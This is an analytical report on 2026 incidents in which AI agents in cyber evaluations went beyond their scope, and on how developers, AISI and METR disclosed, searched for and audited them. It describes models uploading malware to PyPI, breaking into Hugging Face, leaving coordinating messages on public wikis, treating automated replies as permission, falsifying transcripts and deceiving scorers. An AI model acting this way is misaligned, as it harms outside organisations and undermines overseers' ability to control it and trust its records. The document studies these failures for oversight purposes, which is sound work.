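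Training of this kind clearly affects the score, but it could also teach a model what an alignment test looks like. Anthropic measured the result in another simulation. Anthropic has not found a single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes across several models and did not become more common as training went on.

Replays of the real incidents are slightly better evidence, because the models see actual records rather than ones an auditor invented. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its PyPI plan, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Opus 5 every time. In replays of the research model's incident, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The replays cover only the next turn, and a model might still suspect that it is being tested. Some of the improvement is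 probably real, at least for Mythos 5.1, but nobody yet knows how much of it would remain if a model were sure it wasn't being watched.

### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations

AISI first used its scenarios in September to test OpenAI's models. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The October figures of 32%, 7% and 0% come from the same evaluation. OpenAI's misuse filters were off, and Souly and colleagues expect the filters would have blocked much of this behaviour.

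In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone wrong in early testing, it asked the user for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, and the scaffold always sent the same automatic reply, which told Astra to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes even after noting that the message was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Asking is a good sign in itself, but an agent can use the standard automatic reply found in many evaluations as an excuse to go ahead.

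Astra's results are especially hard to interpret because it often recognized the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results were fabricated, and recognizing this may have made Astra more willing to attack. But some of its reasons were wrong. In one run, it wrongly claimed that a string was one character too short to be genuine. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues argue that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. The attacks are therefore good evidence that Astra failed to follow instructions, but weaker evidence that it would knowingly harm real people.

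The standard prompt listed the networks that were in scope and did not mention the public internet. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is 8%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The added sentence might also have less effect in longer tests. These simulations lasted at most 200 turns, while Mythos 5's PyPI run went on for almost 1,900 actions, and a reminder about scope had lost much of its effect on that model after three turns.

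## What evaluation and incident reports disclose and leave out

The organisations whose tests went wrong wrote most of the documents about these incidents and decided what to leave out. How much a reader can learn also depends on the kind of document.

### Kinds of document

A system card covers many tests of one model and comes out with its release. It is usually the best place to find a developer's scores, but it can describe only behaviour that the developer thought to test for. Anthropic's earlier cards described milder forms of the behaviour behind its four incidents. Claude Fable 5, for example, took part in price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real, so its cards did not show how far a model might go in one.

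Posts by government institutes are shorter and usually cover one result or event. AISI's post about its July incident describes the four most significant behaviours, and the full list of 19 out-of-scope actions is in a technical report. According to the legal news service Out-Law, that report is 35 pages long and discusses five possible contributing factors.

Research papers give the most detail about methods. The ExploitGym paper, for example, reports how often its AI judges disagreed with human reviewers, so a reader can estimate how many of the accepted successes are wrong. Papers also take longer to publish than incident posts. AISI published its incident post a week after the alert, but its study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did took until late October.

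An incident report reconstructs one event in chronological order. It can show that something happened, but it can rarely show how often it would happen again, because there are no comparison runs.

Transcripts are the most direct evidence, but they are rarely released. Anthropic has published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Outsiders can use it to check Anthropic's claim that the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three places. Anthropic chose the case that worried it most, rather than a flattering one. But this is only one of the seven runs in its four incidents, so it can't show whether the model usually behaves that way.

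### A system card and an AISI post compared

The table compares OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra with AISI's post about its July incident.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra system card | AISI incident post |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Names the model and the reasoning effort | Names two of the seven models, without checkpoints |
| Safeguards | OpenAI's August report describes testing maximum cyber capability with misuse filters off | Developers' misuse filters off |
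| Tools | Web search and up to 64 assistant copies in the laboratory attacks | Open internet access, but no list of tools |
| Budget | Hours taken by the laboratory attacks | None given |
| Number of runs | Five attempts per flaw on ExploitBench, four per program on SRE-Bench | 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Failures | 12 of 22 Sandbox Bench challenges unsolved | Some prompts misconfigured, but no count and no success rate |
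| Uncertainty | OpenAI suspects that the perfect ExploitBench score is too high | No intervals, but AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or what the agents believed |

Some of these gaps are understandable because AISI wrote its post to explain an incident rather than to report a score. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview gave the token budget and the number of attempts.

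The post doesn't give the budget for each run, so readers can't work out how often Mythos 5 went out of scope per hour of work. It did so in 9 of its 43 runs. That would be one such run for every 143 hours of work if each run lasted 30 hours, or one for every 14 if each lasted three. AISI's own researchers found that leaving out the budget is common.

The system card is more informative about attempts, but its headline score of 100% is easy to quote without these conditions.

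### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | Unauthorised activity began | Tester recognised it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| OpenAI, entry into Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |

AISI was the quickest to notice, but this was partly luck, because the agent's use of Tor triggered AISI's general security monitoring. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

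Anthropic received no alert and found its incidents only by searching old records. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the June alert and connected its agents with Hugging Face only after another alert in July.

Outside researchers discovered another case and reported on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests. According to Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, OpenAI had kept this secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, then counted 18 more undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say in its statement about the wiki what it had known or when.

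The wiki case is a reason to doubt that company disclosures cover everything. Agents had left messages on public websites, where anyone could find them, but outsiders have no comparable way to discover an incident that left traces only in a company's logs.

### What Anthropic's searches can rule out

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The review covered 141,006 runs.

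Anthropic used AI agents to search so many records quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, and discovered the fourth incident in them. A more careful reading of the 141,006 runs in the first search would not have found this incident, because its transcripts were not among them.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from its Frontier Red Team, training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as the logs of subordinate agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

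The share of incidents that such a search finds is the product of three rates:

share found = C × R₁ × R₂

C is the share of incidents whose transcripts are in the collection, R₁ is the share of those that the initial scan flags, and R₂ is the share of flagged incidents that the reviewer recognises. If these were, for example, 95%, 90% and 90%, the search would find only 77% of incidents, even though each step looks reliable on its own. The wider collection mainly improved C, which was the weak point in July.

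Finding the four known incidents again was a weak test of the scan because there were only four and Anthropic had already studied them, so it knew what to look for.

Checking a random sample by hand would not help much either. If people read 1,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that never reached the second stage and found no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 1.4 million transcripts. Planting realistic incidents among the records would be a better check. If the search found all 100 of 100 planted cases, its detection rate for incidents of that kind would probably be above 96%.

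The search could also miss incidents for reasons unrelated to its size. Claude might accept a model's excuses, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when it read Mythos 5's reasoning. Transcripts can be inaccurate. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. And a developer's records may omit tests that other organisations run with its models. AISI's own security alert, not Anthropic's search, revealed what Mythos 5 had done there.

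Anthropic's records therefore probably do not contain many other obvious attacks on outside systems. The search gives much less assurance about subtle attacks, and Anthropic's conclusion does not rule out less serious incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that Anthropic still took until August to find an incident from January. Difficulty finding incidents also weakens legal duties to report them, because those duties begin only once a company knows about an incident.

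### What companies withhold, and why

Victims' names are the easiest omission to justify. Anthropic says it can't yet release more transcripts because it has to protect the affected organisations. OpenAI calls one company whose service its agents used "Organization 1". Readers can usually understand what a model did without the names, but journalists can't ask the victims whether the account is accurate.

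Details of an attack can help other attackers, which is a reason to leave them out of a report. That reason is weaker once the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Hugging Face's technical report on the break-in includes specific code and evidence from its systems.

Commercial secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it allowed them at most 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. They paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name that one agent had given itself.

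A paraphrase can lose important information, such as the uncertainty in an agent's "probably out of scope" if it becomes "out of scope". But the paraphrases are marked, so readers know where they are relying on one. Wijk and colleagues also state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but people who saw the original material are vouching for it.

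Beyond redactions, OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions. It seems sensible to trust the report's factual findings more than its emphasis.

Journalists criticised OpenAI's own reports. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with the short update OpenAI posted at about the same time. OpenAI's technical report in August ran to 37 pages, but in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found that it still left out the prompt given to the agents, any code, and the striking agent messages that OpenAI's staff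 had shown at the Black Hat security conference.

The missing prompt is the most serious of these gaps, because OpenAI's later experiments suggest that instructions can strongly affect how often agents attack infrastructure. Without the original prompt, outsiders can't judge how much the instructions contributed or repeat the test under the same conditions. The missing code matters less for understanding the models' behaviour. The complaint about messages is only partly fair, since the report quotes an early note in which an agent asked others for a file.

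OpenAI also limited the report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report therefore contains little about why staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert. Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general had asked the company for more details, according to CyberScoop.

### Corrections and updates

Anthropic adds dated notes to its reports when it corrects them. On 3 August, it corrected the name of OpenAI's evaluation in its July report. On 10 September, it corrected two details in the full assessment it had published the day before. It changed the time PyPI took to remove the malicious package from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the internal research model had got into from several to one.

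The July report had already said the package was online for roughly one hour. Anyone comparing the two reports on 9 September would have found a contradiction and might have trusted the newer, more thorough one. The dated note shows which figure is right and lets readers work out which news stories may have repeated the wrong one.

AISI changed GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" from two completions to three without explaining why, so readers can't tell whether it corrected a mistake, counted differently or ran the test again.

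OpenAI kept the original text of its 21 July disclosure and put dated updates above it. The original refers to a "pre-release model". In an update a week later, OpenAI explained that this was an internal research prototype it never intended to release. The original also says the models were looking for test solutions, an explanation that Wijk and colleagues later revised. The last update directs readers to the August findings, but someone who reads only the main text will still get the older explanation.

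### Fast or complete disclosure

OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement one day after discovering it, when it still understood little about the causes. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start its own search two days later. If OpenAI had waited for its technical report on 26 August, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open internet connection for another five weeks.

Even a few days' delay in reporting an incident can matter. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July. Out-of-scope activity in AISI's test began on 25 July, mostly by Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Before Anthropic could finish a public report, other evaluators needed to know what Mythos 5 had done. A private warning can be faster than publication and doesn't have to explain why the model acted as it did.

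Anthropic's July report also shows that quick disclosure can lead to mistakes. In it, Anthropic missed an incident, dated the earliest activity to April instead of January, and gave an explanation that it later changed. The company says its wish to disclose quickly limited its early analysis. Most of the report's description of what the agents did held up, and the later changes were mainly about why it had happened and whether there were more cases.

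A first notice should therefore describe the known events, identify who may be affected and state that the search is unfinished, leaving explanations for later. A slower report may not be more accurate on every point, as Anthropic's 90-minute error shows, but only a longer investigation could include the experiments that changed the company's view of the causes.

Companies can also publish in stages. Anthropic followed its July report with a post on 31 August about changes to its procedures, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the full assessment in September. Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July and a detailed account less than two weeks later. Hugging Face had an easier job than OpenAI, which had to examine millions of runs as well as the damage to its own systems.

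### Standards for reporting incidents

After the wiki incident, OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing incidents as well as its models' general tendencies. System cards mostly report such tendencies, so an incident between releases has no obvious place in them.

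OpenAI published a voluntary framework on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases the company will report, how it decides to disclose them and what each report will include. It came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The process could help staff connect early warnings, which OpenAI failed to do in May and June.

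Anthropic has promised a similar process for regularly publishing findings about its models beyond what appears in system cards, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Under either scheme, the company still decides whether a case meets its own criteria. Outsiders can judge those decisions only when they learn of a case some other way, as they did with the wiki.

Government rules don't necessarily fill this gap. In the European Union, reports of serious incidents go to the authorities rather than the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. The abandoned wiki full of agents' messages also doesn't fit the EU's categories well, because it involved no clear security breach or measurable harm. Yet such cases can be important warnings, and the notes OpenAI's agents left each other in May turned out to be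 one.

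## How outsiders verify results

Readers who don't want to rely on a developer's own account of a test can look for an outside check, which may involve anything from rereading what the developer published to spending weeks in its offices. With more access, outsiders can catch more kinds of error, but the developer often gains more say over what the outsiders publish.

### Rereading the report and rerunning the test

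Anyone can check a published report for faulty arithmetic, missing conditions or conclusions that go beyond the data, as Ho did in reviewing the evidence on Mythos Preview. But readers can't uncover evidence that the developer left out or recorded wrongly.

Reviewers who see a private document may also be unable to check its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR. They worked only from the company's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate.

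Such a review can still lead to changes in the report. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI models automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated version, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update.

Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, such as AgentCyberRange, to check whether a score depended on the developer's scaffold or on a lucky run. If the model is closed, they usually have to use the version sold to customers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that this version's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits can prevent outsiders from collecting enough runs. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time outsiders test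 it. Lasting access to the same version would let others repeat a test and make it harder for a developer to report only its best runs.

A rerun can produce a different score even if neither team made a mistake. Suppose a developer reports 33 successes on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and an outside team gets 27. If the two results were independent samples from equally capable agents, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. Since both teams used the same flaws, comparing their results flaw by flaw would be more informative than comparing the totals.

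### How limited access distorts a result

Evaluators who arrange special access can test a model before its release and without its misuse filters. Charnock and colleagues look separately at what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they get. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Might suit |
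|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs ("black box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on chosen data ("grey box") | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | See and change the model's internals ("white box") | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

Testing with the filters off still counts as black-box access, because evaluators see only what goes into the model and what comes out.

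Limited access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability, a false negative. If an agent fails because it refused, evaluators who can't read its reasoning may mistake the refusal for inability. Evaluators may also never find the prompt or scaffold that would have worked. Retraining the model on relevant examples can bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't.

Lack of time has a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a suitable scaffold or repeat failed runs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 60% over ten attempts and about 5% over 60.

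A false positive is the opposite error, in which evaluators overestimate what the model can do. More access should reduce these errors too, because evaluators could repeat surprising results and would know more about what caused them. For example, an outsider who knew nothing about GPT-6 Astra's training data might have attributed its perfect score on ExploitBench entirely to skill.

A drawback of longer evaluations is that the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version that the outsiders never tested. One kind of access also can't fully replace another. For example, even complete documentation may not reveal a hidden behaviour that evaluators could find by examining the model's internals.

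METR's check of Claude Mythos 5 shows the limits of a quick test. METR (2026) reported in June that it had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary API. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its ability. METR concluded that the model was roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. The tasks also tested capability, so they couldn't predict how Mythos 5 would behave in AISI's cyber range the following month.

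For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR much deeper access, including access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Having one evaluator assess four companies in the same exercise also makes it harder for any company to choose favorable tests.

### Tests by two institutes

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. Neither institute had a commercial interest in the score, and each could catch the other's mistakes. But because the assessment was joint, their agreement doesn't count as two independent results, and a fault in ExploitBench would have affected both institutes' findings.

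In their joint study of token budgets, AISI and Irregular each used their own private tasks, and both found the same logarithmic pattern. A fault in one set of tasks is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Agreement across different tasks is stronger evidence for a general finding than repeating the same test, which is more useful for checking a particular score.

### Confirming a newly found software flaw

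Claims about new software flaws are easier to verify than scores, because the flaw is in code that other people can examine. The finder sends the software's maintainers a description and an input that triggers the problem. If the maintainers can reproduce the problem, they publish a fix, which outsiders can compare with the original claim. The maintainers know the software well and usually have no stake in the AI model's reputation.

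In 2026, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in the code of curl, a data-transfer program. Curl's lead maintainer confirmed one, which was minor, and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. A developer that mentioned only the confirmed flaw would have misled readers, who also need to know how many reports the maintainers rejected. Five reports are also too few to establish a confirmation rate. By the Wilson formula, one confirmation in five is consistent with a rate anywhere from 4% to 62%.

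Repairing a serious flaw can take months, and publishing the details before then would help attackers. The finder can meanwhile commit to a finding without revealing it. It writes the finding down as a text *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes only the output of a cryptographic hash function:

c = H(m, r)

The function turns any input into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the input from the string or find a different input that gives the same string. After the repair, the finder publishes the description *m* and the random number *r*. Anyone can then recompute the string *c* and confirm that the finder had already written exactly that description when it published *c*. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely descriptions and testing each one against *c*.

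A matching string proves only that the text existed by a certain date. It doesn't show that the flaw was serious or that a model found it without human help. A developer could also commit to 100 suspected flaws and later reveal only the 30 that turned out to be real. The 70 it never revealed should count as unconfirmed.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation on the developer's premises can go further than any of these checks. In the best-documented example, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, investigating the Hugging Face attack.

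On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table lists those needs, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and compares them with what the investigators got.

| What METR said investigators need | What they got at OpenAI |
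|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

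The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last one.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and the remedies it planned. The report therefore provides independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or has since fixed the problem.

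The investigators learned much more from their later visits. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not what share stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

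To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 messages can't support a much stronger claim, because even a perfect match would be consistent with a true share of 96%. The check reduced their dependence on OpenAI's selection of transcripts, although OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the messages.

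The lack of access to the main model was a bigger limitation. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Wijk and colleagues therefore couldn't rerun it with altered evidence to see whether it would still attack, as AISI and Anthropic could with Mythos 5. Wijk and colleagues could only read what the agents had written and done, which makes it harder to determine why the agents acted as they did.

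METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. They could not have handled so much data in six days without it. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could use GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between the first and last visits.

The investigators' AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than people could check in the time available. One overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI reader also described a code change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face without making clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators asked another AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader's account might have been too harsh.

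Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they can't rule out that it lied. A model from another developer might have detected some of the errors, because it would be less likely to share Sol's biases. But without AI readers, the investigators could not have covered the material at all.

### Transcripts as evidence

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the reviewed transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, so the changes probably don't affect their main conclusions. But obvious changes are the easiest to find, and the automated search missed several that the investigators noticed in other ways, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

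The record of an agent's actions is usually better evidence than the agent's own explanation, but only if the agent can't change the record. In this case, the agents' written reasoning was sometimes better evidence than the record of their actions, because they didn't seem to try to alter the reasoning and often wrote openly in it about deceiving the scorer. An agent that expected people to read its reasoning might have written less openly.

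A pattern found in hundreds of transcripts would still hold if a few of them had been altered, but a story about one agent might not. Many of the report's most striking details are stories about a single agent, and AI readers selected and summarised some of them.

Investigators can also compare transcripts with records that the agents could not change. For the break-in, they can use Hugging Face's own logs once the company has locked the intruders out. The copy of the message board is less reliable, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues think significant tampering is unlikely, because they never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message. Evaluators could avoid this doubt by keeping the main record on a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

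### Criticism of the terms

Critics online called the investigation too small and too narrow. They objected that OpenAI had set the dates and scope, could remove text from the report, and could decide not to invite the investigators back. Some praised the work but said nobody should call a report independent on those terms.

The investigators had anticipated this concern in the report, writing that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. OpenAI had given them access voluntarily and might have refused any outside investigation if they had made tougher demands.

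The criticism of the report's scope seems stronger than the suggestion that OpenAI shaped the findings, since the report contains a great deal that embarrasses the company. But trusting the findings doesn't help with questions that the agreement left out, including those that matter most for judging OpenAI's conduct.

### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

By 9 September METR had also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, on broader terms than at OpenAI. Anthropic gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

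METR's separate review of the AISI incident was at an earlier stage in late October, when AISI was still sharing the transcripts. The public analyses so far come from AISI and Anthropic, and both organisations had a part in what went wrong. An outside reviewer could help establish how much the test itself contributed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that faulty instructions had ruled out the intended route, which made the task very difficult or even impossible within the rules.

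METR also tests agents, so it has had to examine its own records. In August it said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents attacking third parties.

### More access, but not always more public evidence

METR's longest stay at a developer produced a report with large gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

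METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but can't judge whether the hidden evidence supports the estimate. The benchmark analysis gives 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times.

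| METR's work | Access | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's misalignment report, October | One internal document | Could redact or block the review, but did neither |
| Anthropic's research speed, November | Eleven weeks, with interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

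METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had promised evaluators more freedom before these reports came out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a Ukrainian-language report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under these terms, Anthropic can't block publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as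 customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The work behind the November reports began in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so the new terms have not yet been clearly tested.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works alongside some of those employees in a shared research centre. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

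Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for these assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The October terms also address part of the complaint about control over publication. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and can end the arrangement.

Outsiders also need repeatable tests as well as access, so that a second evaluator could confirm a result without relying on METR's judgement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

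Wider access makes an evaluator more attractive to attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole a key it used to access public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, using temporary accounts that give access only to the material they need. Charnock and colleagues note that auditors in other industries already work under similar controls.

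## How overseeing autonomous models differs from overseeing conventional software

Access controls, logs and outside audits all come from conventional software security. Engineers can read a conventional program's code to see what it does, and they can usually expect the same input to produce the same result. Neither is true of an AI agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addresses how much of the established practice still applies. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI.) The practices build on existing security guidance but add to it because agents behave unpredictably and can act on their own.

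### Specifications and abilities found by testing

Conventional assurance starts from a specification, a written description of what a program must do. Engineers test the program against it, and when the program does something else, they can search the code for the cause. A payroll program can't send emails unless somebody wrote or included code that sends them.

A model's developer has no such description of the model's abilities. It trains the model and then runs tests to find out what the model can do. If nobody thinks of the right test, an ability or unwanted behavior stays unknown. This happened at Anthropic, which had never given its models a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Tests of conventional software miss things too, but engineers can also inspect the code, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way.

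Developers could make up for this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI regards a full safety case as a long-term aim because models gain new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Aircraft makers can argue from the known properties of a design, but model developers have to rely mostly on tests of earlier versions, which may not share the behaviour that matters.

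### Faults that vary from run to run

A fault in conventional software is usually repeatable, apart from some that depend on timing. An engineer reproduces it, changes the code and runs the same test again. If the test passes, the repair has probably worked.

An agent's faults often appear in only some runs. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a team that ran the test ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Confirming a repair takes even more runs. If the true rate of a bad action is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a team needs about 3/*p* runs with no failures. Showing that an action happens less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 3,000 clean runs. A long attempt on AISI's range with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, and at that price 3,000 runs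 would cost $255,000.

Even that result would apply only to the test conditions. Adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced GPT-6 Astra's attacks in AISI's simulations, so a small change could also undo a repair that had looked reliable.

### Version control and checkpoints

Programmers keep their code under version control, which records every change, who made it and usually why. If a new release doesn't work properly, they can find the change that caused the problem and undo it without altering the rest of the code.

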